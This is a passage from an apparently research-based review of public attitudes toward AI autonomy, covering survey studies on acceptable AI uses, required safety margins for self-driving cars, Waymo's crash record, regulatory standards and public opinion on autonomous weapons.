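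Danger explained only part of the differences. People wanted less automation where they thought it would take away personal fulfilment, and more where they trusted the agent or expected to save money. Privacy concerns varied a lot between areas but did not predict how much automation people wanted once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for the other factors. Many participants were happy for an agent to do most of the work as long as a person kept the final say. The tasks included medical ones but none involving missiles, and people's preferences about their own travel bookings may not carry over to decisions that affect strangers.

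### A hundred specific uses of AI

The largest differences come from *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), which asked 589 Americans about 100 things people might do with AI or to it. Each participant judged 12 of them, so about 70 people rated each one. For each, participants reported their experience of it, ticked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, reduces accountability), and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

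Average acceptability ratings ranged from 1.31, for letting AI make decisions about launching nuclear bombs, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant, which is not really a use of AI. The most acceptable use was help with office tasks such as drafting emails, at 5.88. Differences between the items accounted for 36.7% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with the 2.4% that all four attributes explained in the conjoint experiment.

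Several items describe an AI that works without any human involved. They come close to holding autonomy constant while the task changes:

| Task done by AI alone | Acceptability (1–7) | Ticked "risky" | Ticked "beneficial" | Ticked "unnatural" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentencing without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 50% |
| Surgery by a robot with no human doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 28% | 63% |
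| Flying passenger planes with no pilots on board | 1.94 | 93% | 24% | 58% |
| Hiring without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 45% | 51% |
| Grading students' work without human review | 3.23 | 52% | 44% | 25% |
| Driving a car with no human on board | 3.43 | 94% | 35% | 28% |
| Customer service without human involvement | 5.12 | 22% | 67% | 25% |

The gap between sentencing and customer service is more than three points on a scale that spans six. Letting AI make decisions about launching conventional bombs or missiles scored even lower than sentencing, at 1.34, although the description didn't say whether a human could step in. The item nearest to content moderation, though not a close match, is probably relying on AI to choose all the news, entertainment and social media one sees, which people found fairly acceptable (4.86).

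These ratings contradict the conjoint experiment for the domains both studies cover. In the conjoint experiment, surgery and armed drones did slightly better than cars, though not significantly. In these ratings, robot surgery is 1.5 points below driverless cars, and missile launches are 2.1 points below.

#### How well five qualities predict acceptability

Eriksson and colleagues then tried to predict the acceptability of each item from the share of people who had ticked each quality. For the 40 uses of AI by organisations, their equation is:

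Acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

For robot surgery, 96% of raters ticked "risky", 28% "beneficial", 24% "dishonest", 63% "unnatural" and 49% "reduces accountability". With these percentages, the equation gives a rating of 5.92 − 1.57 + 0.29 − 0.54 − 1.65 − 0.49 = 1.96, close to the actual 1.90. For AI in drug discovery, it gives 4.93, and the actual rating was 4.89. Unnaturalness accounts for 1.28 of the roughly three-point difference between these two medical uses, and risk for only 0.89.

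That doesn't necessarily mean people care more about nature than about safety. Raters could tick a box to say a use was risky, but not say how risky. Over 90% ticked it for each of driverless cars, robot surgery and missile launches, so their answers would look much the same even if they thought missiles vastly more dangerous. The "unnatural" answers may have reflected some of the fear that the risk box couldn't record. The questionnaire also didn't measure dread or controllability, so we can't tell whether those qualities would have done better.

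To test the five qualities, Eriksson and colleagues left out one item at a time, fitted an equation to the other 99 and used it to predict the missing one. The predictions captured 91.4% of the variation between items, compared with 69.6% when the equation used only risk and benefit. An earlier German study of 71 AI scenarios had found risk and benefit nearly sufficient, but it measured how people valued AI capabilities and outcomes, not whether they found particular uses of AI acceptable.

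The 91.4% figure may overstate how well the five qualities predict acceptability. The researchers picked them from a list of twelve because they were the best predictors in a pilot study with a similar set of uses. Averaging over about 70 people also removes most of the disagreement between individuals, so the figure is a poor guide to how well one could predict a single person's view. The same people ticked the qualities and rated acceptability in one sitting, so someone who disliked a use might have ticked "risky" and "unnatural" to express that dislike.

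Eriksson and colleagues checked for this last problem by separating the people who found a use acceptable from those who found it unacceptable, then giving the two groups' perceptions equal weight. That way, an unpopular use would no longer look risky just because most of its raters disliked it. The five qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation. This check may be too harsh, because presumably very few people found AI missile launches acceptable, and giving a handful of raters half the weight makes the measure noisy. The real figure probably lies between 46.6% and 91.4%.

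The two camps mostly agreed on which items were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly agreed on which were beneficial (0.20). People may therefore see a use as beneficial partly because they like it. If so, the equation overstates how much acceptance a company could gain by advertising benefits.

#### Experience and acceptance

People with more experience of AI in general found its uses somewhat more acceptable (a correlation of 0.22). Experience of a particular use also correlated with acceptance of that use, with a median correlation of 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for organisational ones. People with experience of a use tended to see it as more beneficial and as less risky, dishonest and unnatural. These perceptions accounted for about 44% of the link between experience and acceptance.

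Eriksson and colleagues suggest a feedback loop: people take up the uses they find acceptable, then grow more accepting as they gain experience. The most widely experienced uses did tend to be the most acceptable, with correlations of about 0.7. But the survey took place at a single point in time, and people who already like AI are more likely to try it. The correlation was weaker, though still positive, for organisational uses, which people often encounter without having chosen to, as when a company replaces its call centre with a chatbot. This suggests that choice explains some of the link but not all of it.

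It would be rash to extend this to weapons or surgery. Average experience, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.34 for driverless cars, 1.17 for robot surgery without a doctor and 1.07 for AI decisions on missile launches. Hardly any respondents had experience with any of the three, and those who reported experience with the missile decisions may not have read the question carefully.

### Why broad labels show small gaps

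The simplest reason the two kinds of study disagree is that a label such as "healthcare" covers tasks that people judge very differently. The uses of AI by organisations in Eriksson and colleagues' list fall into four categories of ten uses each. Averaging the ratings within each category makes most of the differences disappear:

| Category | Average | Least acceptable use | Most acceptable use |
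|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace and employment | 4.45 | Hiring without human review (2.73) | Help with office tasks (5.88) |
| Critical infrastructure and public safety | 3.43 | Decisions on launching nuclear bombs (1.31) | Detecting financial fraud (5.60) |
| Education, healthcare and public services | 3.16 | Managing childbirth by robot (1.75) | Drug discovery (4.89) |
| Governance and legal systems | 2.97 | Criminal sentencing without human review (1.85) | Predicting and preventing crimes (4.00) |

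Three of the four averages are within half a point of each other, while ratings within the infrastructure category differ by more than four points. A person asked to rate "AI in public safety" has to decide whether to think of fraud detection or nuclear weapons, and averaging many people's ratings will blend the two.

Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (Not) Use AI?*, found the same thing on a smaller scale. They asked 197 people whether various AI systems should be developed. Some judged five systems that would replace a human worker, and the others judged five that would help with personal health. Average approval was about 59% for the worker-replacing systems and 84% for the health systems. But approval of the worker-replacing systems ranged from 38% for an AI elementary-school teacher to 83% for the most popular of the five.

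Some differences between domains still appear under broad labels. *Beyond Risk Reduction* reports a survey of 10,294 people in China, who rated eleven kinds of AI application, including medical robots and autonomous vehicles. Average acceptance ranged from 3.96 out of 7 for virtual companions to 5.66 for household robots. This 1.7-point range is much larger than any difference between domains in the conjoint experiment, but much smaller than the 4.6 points between nuclear launches and office help in the American study. Chinese and American respondents may differ for other reasons.

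A system's purpose can matter even within the same domain. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2015 American experiment on autonomous weapons. Support was 61% when the researchers presented the weapons as protecting US soldiers and more effective than the alternatives, but 41% when they presented them as offensive and no more effective.

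Respondents to the conjoint experiment may also not have pictured the scenarios in much detail. If the effects add up, a fully autonomous car that is right 85% of the time would score about 3.14 out of 5 for support, slightly above the neutral midpoint, and an equivalent armed drone would score 3.19. Such a car would be extremely dangerous, so people were probably responding to the general idea of AI in cars and to whether the percentage looked high. The wording probably made the scenarios harder to picture, because it described accuracy partly in terms of false positives, which make sense for deleted posts or cancer tests but are hard to define for driving.

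Besides vagueness, differences in what respondents were told may explain part of the gap between the studies. Kreps and colleagues told respondents how accurate each system was, while Eriksson and colleagues left them to guess. Someone who rates robot surgery at 1 out of 7 might believe that the robot would kill many patients, or might object to it even if it were as good as a surgeon. Evidence of good performance could change the person's mind in the first case, but probably not in the second. The large differences in acceptance between specific tasks are real, but they mix beliefs about how well AI performs with objections to letting it act alone.

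*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), an experiment registered in May 2026, could separate the two. Chan and Kurtis planned to randomly assign 1,500 Americans to read about either autonomous weapons or AI judges. The AI either acts alone or has a human who authorises or can override each decision. Participants first choose between the AI and the current human system, assuming both produce the same outcomes. Those who refuse the AI are asked again with its outcomes improved by 1%, 5%, 10% and so on, until they switch or still refuse at 100%. The point at which people switch resembles a risk adjustment factor. Because the design crosses domain with autonomy, it directly tests the interaction between them. The registration contains no results.

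## Loss of control: self-driving cars

Drivers can slow down in the rain, keep well back from a lorry or refuse to drive after a drink, and these choices make the danger feel manageable. Self-driving cars may crash less often, but the people inside can no longer use skill or care to prevent the crashes that remain. This loss of control may explain why people demand more safety from self-driving cars.

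Loss of control is a popular explanation. In Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?*, the psychologist Azim Shariff mentions people's aversion to risks they can't control as one reason to expect a backlash against early accidents. But the explanation is an interpretation of survey answers, and researchers can test it. If losing control is the problem, people should mind self-driving cars much less when the human-driven alternative gives them no control either, as in a taxi, but they still seem to mind.

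### How much safer people want self-driving cars to be

In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent measured the extra safety people want from self-driving cars without asking for it directly. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, shopping malls and bus stations in South Korea and China, and randomly assigned each person to judge either human-driven or self-driving cars. After exclusions, 549 Koreans and 499 Chinese remained.

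All participants first read statistics on road deaths and injuries, and the self-driving group also read a description of the technology. They then judged a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. The frequencies for deaths ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. Participants could answer "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept", and the researchers counted the last two as acceptance.

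They then fitted a logarithmic curve to each group's answers:

A = a − b · log₁₀(f)

A is the share of people who accept a risk, f is how often the harm happens, and a and b are numbers estimated from the answers. Each tenfold increase in deaths therefore lowers acceptance by the same number of percentage points. The curves fit the answers closely, with R² above 0.9 in every case.

The last step is to read the curves backwards, by choosing a share of people and finding the frequency that this share accepts in each group. Half of the Koreans accepted 1.0 deaths a year per 100,000 people from human driving, but only 0.22 from self-driving. They implicitly wanted self-driving cars to be 1.0 / 0.22 ≈ 4.5 times as safe. Liu and colleagues repeated this for shares from 30% to 80% and averaged the ratios:

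| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

They summarise the results for deaths as showing that people require self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, although the Korean average is a little higher.

South Korea's actual road death rate was 8.5 per 100,000 people a year. That is 8.5 times what half of the Korean respondents accepted from human drivers, and 38 times what they accepted from self-driving cars. In China the actual rate was about 90 times the accepted level for human driving. A regulator who applied these limits literally would have to ban human drivers too. People evidently live with far more risk than they say they accept, presumably because they need to get to work and could state a low limit in the survey without giving anything up.

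The ratios between the risks people accept from human driving and from self-driving cars seem more robust than the risk levels themselves. Half of the Chinese respondents accepted only 0.21 deaths per 100,000 from human driving, about a fifth of the Korean figure, yet their ratio at that point was 4.2. But the risk scale covered four tenfold steps, and a factor of 4.5 is only about two thirds of one step. A slight reluctance to tick "easy to accept" can therefore show up as a demand for much greater safety, and few people have a firm sense of the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 450,000.

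### Taxis and trains as tests of the control explanation

In that survey, "human driving" could include one's own driving, so loss of control might explain the whole ratio. The next two studies removed this possibility. Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese and 273 Korean students to imagine taking a taxi, either with a human driver or with none. In both cases, the taxi had the average safety of all human drivers. The students answered on scales from 1 to 10:

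| Rating | China, human driver | China, self-driving | Korea, human driver | Korea, self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and dread | 3.96 | 6.31 | 3.45 | 6.44 |
| Trust in the driving | 6.38 | 5.37 | 6.19 | 5.14 |
| Acceptance of the trip's risk | 5.44 | 4.71 | 4.57 | 4.01 |
| Willingness to ride | not asked | not asked | 6.12 | 4.64 |

A passenger controls neither taxi, so the loss of personal control can't explain why students accepted less risk from the driverless one.

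Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis to examine why people accepted the driverless taxi less. This method divides the difference in acceptance between the two taxis into parts accounted for by respondents' other answers and a remainder. In China, acceptance was about 0.73 points lower for the driverless taxi. Lower trust accounted for 0.48 points of this difference, and stronger negative feeling accounted for none. In Korea, the difference was 0.56 points. Lower trust accounted for 0.22 points and negative feeling for 0.09, though the latter was too small to distinguish from zero.

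This goes against the affect heuristic, the theory that people judge a technology's risks and benefits from an overall good or bad feeling about it. Feelings mattered more for willingness to ride, so people can apparently think a risk acceptable and still be too frightened to get in. Of the 1.48-point drop in Koreans' willingness to ride, negative feeling accounted for 1.19 and trust for 0.39 (these add up to slightly more than the total because the remainder had the opposite sign).

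The evidence for trust as the explanation is weaker than these numbers suggest. The part of the effect that trust did not explain was 0.49 points in China and 0.25 in Korea, about as large as the part it did explain, though it was not statistically significant. The study also measured trust without varying it. The trust question was about the taxi's driving performance, so students who gave low answers may not have believed that the self-driving taxi was as safe as the text claimed. If so, they were rejecting what they saw as a bigger risk, which can be explained without any special aversion to machines.

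Liu and colleagues then told 120 other Korean students about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. Acceptance of the risk was now almost the same as for the human-driven taxi (4.61 against 4.62), and so was trust, though the driverless taxi still frightened people more. The researchers take this as support for the four-to-five-times figure, but they tested no other multiple, and a taxi twice as safe might also have closed a gap of half a point.

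Larger surveys also find that people prefer human taxi drivers. In a YouGov poll of 1,002 Americans, 78% said they would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one if price and convenience were the same. YouGov's figure for Britain was 85%.

Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that American drivers had become more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains but less comfortable with privately owned self-driving cars and driverless taxis. Loss of control could explain the difference between trains and private cars, since passengers never steer a train. But it doesn't explain the drop for taxis, whose passengers don't steer either. Tracks may matter more than control, because it is easier to imagine a computer coping with a train's few options than with a busy junction.

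A looser version of the explanation is still plausible, in which people may want some human, not necessarily themselves, to be able to act when something goes wrong. A taxi driver at least shares the passenger's interest in arriving alive. When the Greater London Authority asked Londoners about driverless taxis, the most common worry was how the taxis would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies (48%), ahead of road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%). That worry is about how competently the taxi drives rather than the passenger's own lack of control.

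### Drivers who think they are better than average

Overconfidence could still make control matter for people who drive themselves, because those who think they drive unusually well believe they lose more by handing over the wheel. *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows* (Huseyin, 2025) reports that 73% of the more than 1,000 UK drivers surveyed would trust their own judgement more than the car's systems.

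In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. The median answer was 66%. Someone who believes this expects to have about a third as many accidents as the average driver, so a self-driving car would have to be about three times as safe as average to match how safely they think they drive. Most drivers can be safer than average if a reckless minority causes most accidents, but no more than half can be safer than the median driver. Yet in a second survey of 896 people, the typical participant claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers.

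Participants also said how safe a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half answered for a self-driving car and half for a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. People who thought highly of their own driving demanded more safety, and at most levels of safety fewer people would ride with a machine than with an equally safe human. (The exception was the very bottom of the scale. In the second survey, 19 people would ride in a self-driving car even if it ranked among the least safe drivers in the country, and only one person would do so with a human.)

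The third study tested whether overconfidence causes the demand for safer self-driving cars. Shariff and colleagues told about half of 1,925 online participants that people tend to overrate themselves, and gave driving as an example. These participants then placed themselves at the 61st percentile of drivers on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also asked for less safety from a human driver, but not detectably less from self-driving cars.

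So overconfidence is probably not the main reason people want self-driving cars to be so safe, though the two are correlated. Part of the correlation may come from the slider format, since people who favor the high end will choose it for both questions. A stronger correction might have had a larger effect, because the average participant still claimed to drive better than most. But the same correction was strong enough to change what people wanted from human drivers.

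### The crash record of driverless taxis

When these researchers ran their surveys, there was hardly any record to compare people's demands with. There is now a long one, mostly from a single company. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo publishes their crash rates next to estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

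| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 19 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 5.6 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 5.5 |

The last column is calculated from the reduction. If injury crashes fall by 82.1%, 17.9% remain, and 1 / 0.179 is 5.6. That is more than the Koreans (4.0) and the Chinese (2.4) implicitly demanded for injuries.

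The cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the estimate is imprecise. A rough calculation that treats the human figure as exact puts the cars at about 7 to 90 times as safe, so even the low end exceeds the demand for four to five times. Deaths alone are too rare to judge by. At the American average of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three over this distance, and a car five times as safe would have had none or one. Because proving safety takes so many miles, the engineer Philip Koopman argued in Science News, when driverless taxis were just starting, for a target of ten times the safety of the average human driver. He meant the margin to allow for errors in the evidence, not for public fear.

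Waymo has an interest in these figures, and the comparison depends on its assumptions. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate accordingly. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 3.8 times Waymo's. The ratio also varies by city, from about 10 in San Francisco to 2.9 in Los Angeles. The human figures exclude freeways, so the comparison can't show how safe Waymo's cars are on them.

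*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. The study also found Waymo's cars safer than human-driven cars, with 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so modern brakes and airbags explain little of the difference. The reduction in injury crashes has also been stable over time. It was 80% in an early comparison over 7.1 million miles, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises, and Waymo reported 82% at the end of 2025.

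None of this evidence shows that other companies' cars are safe. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every US operator that reports driverless crashes, but it compares the types of crashes, not how often they happen.

### Riders and non-riders

Few Americans have ridden in a self-driving car. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that about 7% had. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the same period. Among people who had ridden in one, 72% would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, compared with 21% of those who had not.

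Some of that gap must come from who chooses to ride. Robotaxi riders are younger, richer and better educated than other Americans, and a terrified person is unlikely to book one. JD Power (2024) found that 76% of riders and 20% of non-riders were confident in self-driving vehicles, but that 34% of non-riders were confident in cities where robotaxis operate. Exposure therefore seems to raise confidence a little even among people who have only seen the cars go by, unless people in those cities were already keener on the technology.

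Some results from Batur and Pendyala's survey are also hard to explain by loss of control. About as many people were comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car (24.7%) as driving alongside one (24.5%), although only riding in one means giving up the wheel. Fewer (16.1%) were comfortable sharing the ride with strangers, which doesn't change who controls the car.

Three in four people said they wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, and riders were just as likely to want this as non-riders. Most riders were still comfortable. The desire for an override seems to be real and lasting, but many people don't require one before they will ride.

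According to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*, the share of Americans who would consider using Waymo rose during 2026, even though their impression of the company worsened.

### Accidents as signals

A good crash record may do little for a company's image if people learn more from single incidents than from averages. Slovic and colleagues developed this idea in the 1980s, against a common way of modelling what an accident costs society. In that model, the cost of an accident that kills N people is N to some power:

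Cost = Nᵅ

If α is 2, one crash that kills ten people counts as 100, while ten crashes that each kill one person count as 10 in total. But the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant counts as zero in the model because it caused no immediate deaths, even though it led to stricter regulation, less use of reactors worldwide and costs far greater than the direct damage.

Slovic and colleagues concluded that the model leaves out what people learn from an accident, which can signal that a technology is more dangerous, or less well understood, than they thought. People learn little about buses when one skids on ice, but when a new car model crashes because of badly designed steering, they learn something about every other car of that model.

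In the first study, 21 women rated ten invented accidents. The more people an accident killed, the more suffering the women thought it caused. But how much it would worry them, and how much effort they thought should go into preventing another, depended on how informative the accident was and was unrelated to the number of deaths.

Then 78 students rated 30 hazards on how much an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning. These ratings correlated at 0.58 with dread risk, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined. The correlation with unknown risk is striking because people in the 2013 replication did not see poorly understood hazards as especially dangerous, and the Italian workers did not see generative AI that way either. So people may be calm about a technology they don't understand until it causes an accident.

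The students rated ordinary cars as a familiar hazard that they did not dread, so a normal crash is a weak signal. A self-driving car should produce stronger signals. For example, Waymo's robotaxis in Atlanta and Austin drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo reported no collisions, so the model above would again give a cost of zero, but the company still recalled its software in December 2025. On 6 November 2026, the regulator opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the date when Waymo said the new software was fully in place.

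A human driver who passes a stopped school bus gets a ticket, and nobody investigates the other drivers in town. Waymo's cars share their software, so a mistake by one is evidence about all of them, as with the faulty steering. It is therefore reasonable to treat the incident as a signal. But the timing is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems. Waymo drove over a third of its total miles to date in the first half of 2026, so most incidents could have happened after the fix even if it made them rarer.

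In the school-bus case, officials might well have acted on repeated traffic violations whatever the public felt. The best-known public reaction came after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Shariff and colleagues note that about 37,000 people died on American roads that year and that none of the other deaths got comparable attention. The share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Other events in those months, including a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, may also have contributed to the rise.

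Shariff and colleagues also warn that companies may make such reactions worse by advertising safety. People are particularly hostile to products that cause the harm they are meant to prevent. In one experiment, participants awarded higher damages to fire victims when a smoke alarm had caused the fire than when a refrigerator had. People may react the same way when a car advertised as preventing crashes causes one.

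### What the law asks of a self-driving car

Governments have mostly compared self-driving cars with human drivers, though not always the same kind of driver. None of the main benchmarks requires the cars to be four or five times as safe as the drivers they are compared with.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make the roads safer overall. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. American figures allow a rough estimate of the difference. Science News attributes 29% of fatal accidents to alcohol and 10% to distraction. Assuming no accident involved both, eliminating them would leave 61% of fatal accidents, making drivers about 1.6 times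 as safe (1 / 0.61). Removing accidents caused by speeding and tiredness as well would raise the figure, though perhaps not to four times.

Many countries apply United Nations rules to new cars, and these rules use a similar standard. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves in their lane while the driver stays ready to take over. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and a model of a competent and careful human driver helps determine which collisions are preventable. The driver can override the system at any time, and so keeps some of the control that people are thought to miss in self-driving cars. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a wider regulation that also covers vehicles with no driver ready to take over. The draft requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured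 argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough.

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving asked only for a "positive balance of risks", meaning that automated driving must do less harm than human driving. As Shariff and colleagues point out, this doesn't specify how much less, so a 1% reduction would pass. The test also counts only total harm, so a car that saved 100 passengers but killed 20 extra cyclists would pass. Waymo's figures show no sign of such a trade-off, with 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists and 93% fewer involving pedestrians. Since 2021, German law has required driverless vehicles to have a human technical supervisor, who can work remotely but must be able to switch the vehicle off.

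Liu and colleagues doubt that the public would support rules requiring self-driving cars to be only as safe as the average driver, or even twice as safe. They propose three bands, in which the risk is unacceptable if the cars are no safer than human drivers, tolerable if they are around four to five times as safe, and broadly acceptable only if they are dozens to hundreds of times as safe. The top band comes from the same stated limits that would rule out human driving, so it is hard to take seriously as a target. The researchers say the scheme is not ready to use in regulation, partly because a strict threshold could lead to more deaths by delaying safer cars.

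The United States relies more on monitoring than on a safety threshold set in advance. A 2017 bill in Congress would have allowed self-driving cars that were as safe as human-driven ones, but it never became law. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards for equipment such as brakes, operators must report crashes, and NHTSA can demand a recall if it finds a safety defect. Companies also start recalls themselves. Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded lane in San Antonio and ended up in a creek, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. It recalled nearly 4,000 in June 2026 because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026). Under this system, a fleet with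 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers can still face a recall over a fault that has hurt nobody. That approach is closer to how Slovic's participants judged accidents than to a count of expected deaths.

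## Dread: autonomous weapons

Unlike a self-driving car, a weapon that chooses its own targets kills people when it works as intended, so its accuracy affects who dies more than whether anyone dies. If dread explains why people accept AI in some fields and reject it in others, its effect should be clearest for weapons.

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports a December 2020 survey in 28 countries, in which 62% of respondents opposed the use of autonomous weapons, 21% supported it and 17% weren't sure. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), on the blog Duck of Minerva, that such questions mix people's views on autonomy with their views on weapons, so a pacifist would give the same answer as someone who is terrified of robots.

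### Whose dread counts

For a person under attack, an autonomous weapon scores high on most of the scales that make up dread risk. The target didn't choose the risk, the weapon's purpose is to kill, and skill or care offers little protection. Autonomy also takes away one of the victim's few remaining options, appealing to the attacker's humanity, though that chance was already slim with a drone pilot thousands of miles away.

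The catastrophic potential of autonomous weapons is less clear. One drone may kill only a few people, but thousands of weapons with the same software could repeat the same mistake. Friendly forces are also exposed, along with enemies and foreign civilians. The highly automated Patriot missile-defence system has mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles several times.

Most survey respondents are in little danger from autonomous weapons. An American who fills in an online questionnaire has almost no chance of dying in an American drone strike, and may expect the weapon to make the country safer. Such a person can still recognise that the victim has no control, but that is closer to sympathy than to fear. Ipsos's *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published in January 2019, reported that 50% of Indians and 41% of Israelis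 supported the weapons, compared with 24% of Americans. Indians and Israelis might have pictured a weapon that defends them from a hostile neighbour, but that doesn't explain why support was 36% in Brazil.

We can learn little from any of these polls about people who live under armed drones. The nine countries Jungherr and colleagues surveyed did not include Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

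The gap also matters legally. The Martens Clause in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions invokes the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners cite opinion polls as evidence that autonomous weapons violate it. If public conscience includes the people whom the weapons might kill, polls in the countries most likely to own the weapons are an incomplete measure of it.

### How error rates change people's choices

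In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested three common objections to "killer robots": that they make mistakes, that nobody is responsible for what they do, and that killing by machine violates human dignity. In June 2022 they surveyed 999 Americans about an imaginary UN-backed operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. In the scenario, a commander can attack a suspected training camp in a village with either of two drones. A human pilot chooses the first drone's target, while a computer program chooses the second's without further human input. Both drones keep the UN troops out of danger, but either might mistake civilians for insurgents.

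The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. The control group received no information about how often each drone made such mistakes. Three groups read that past operations showed an equal risk, a slightly higher risk for the remote-controlled drone, or a much higher risk for that drone. The fifth group read that the risk was equal and that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths. All participants then chose a drone.

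Only 7% of the control group chose the autonomous one. Rosendorf and colleagues report the other groups' choices as odds ratios. The odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who didn't, so 7% corresponds to odds of 7 / 93 = 0.075. Equal risk multiplied the odds by 2.0, which gives 0.15, or about 13% of people. The same calculation gives the other shares in this table:

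| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Odds ratio, compared with the row above | Approximate share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No information | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 | 13% |
| Slightly higher for the remote-controlled drone | 10.2 | 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 1.2 (not significant) | 66% |

A small advantage in accuracy therefore changed the choice of nearly half the participants, and a large advantage changed few more. The preference for a human pilot seems to be widespread but, for most people, weak. They choose the human when the drones are equally accurate, but switch to the machine when it would spare civilians. About a third still chose the human-piloted drone when it was much more likely to hit the wrong people. They may have had a moral objection, or they may not have believed the figures.

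False beliefs about accuracy explain only a little of the original aversion. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, people guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55% of the time and the remote-controlled drone about 37%. The odds of someone choosing the autonomous drone were 1.036 times higher for each percentage point more accurate they thought it was. Closing the 18-point gap would multiply the odds by 1.036¹⁸ ≈ 1.9, which is almost exactly the effect of the "equal risk" message in the experiment. Both figures suggest that well over 80% of people would still choose the remote-controlled drone if they thought the two were equally accurate.

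The format probably exaggerates the aversion. Participants could at first answer "neither", but the researchers then made them pick a drone, so the 93% who chose the human pilot include people who wanted no strike at all. The effect of the "equal risk" message was no longer reliable when the researchers excluded people who had misremembered the risk figures, or weighted the sample to match the population. The much larger effect of a slight advantage remained reliable in both cases.

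Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and a fourth researcher later ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about errors had similar effects in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, so the original result doesn't seem to depend on Boko Haram being the target.

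### Responsibility and dignity

Philosophers and lawyers have long worried about a "responsibility gap", because it may be unfair to blame a commander for something the machine did unforeseeably, and pointless to blame the machine. But telling participants that officers would be accountable had no detectable effect on their choice (odds ratio 1.2, p = 0.48), and the result was the same in a repeat with a larger sample. Only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice.

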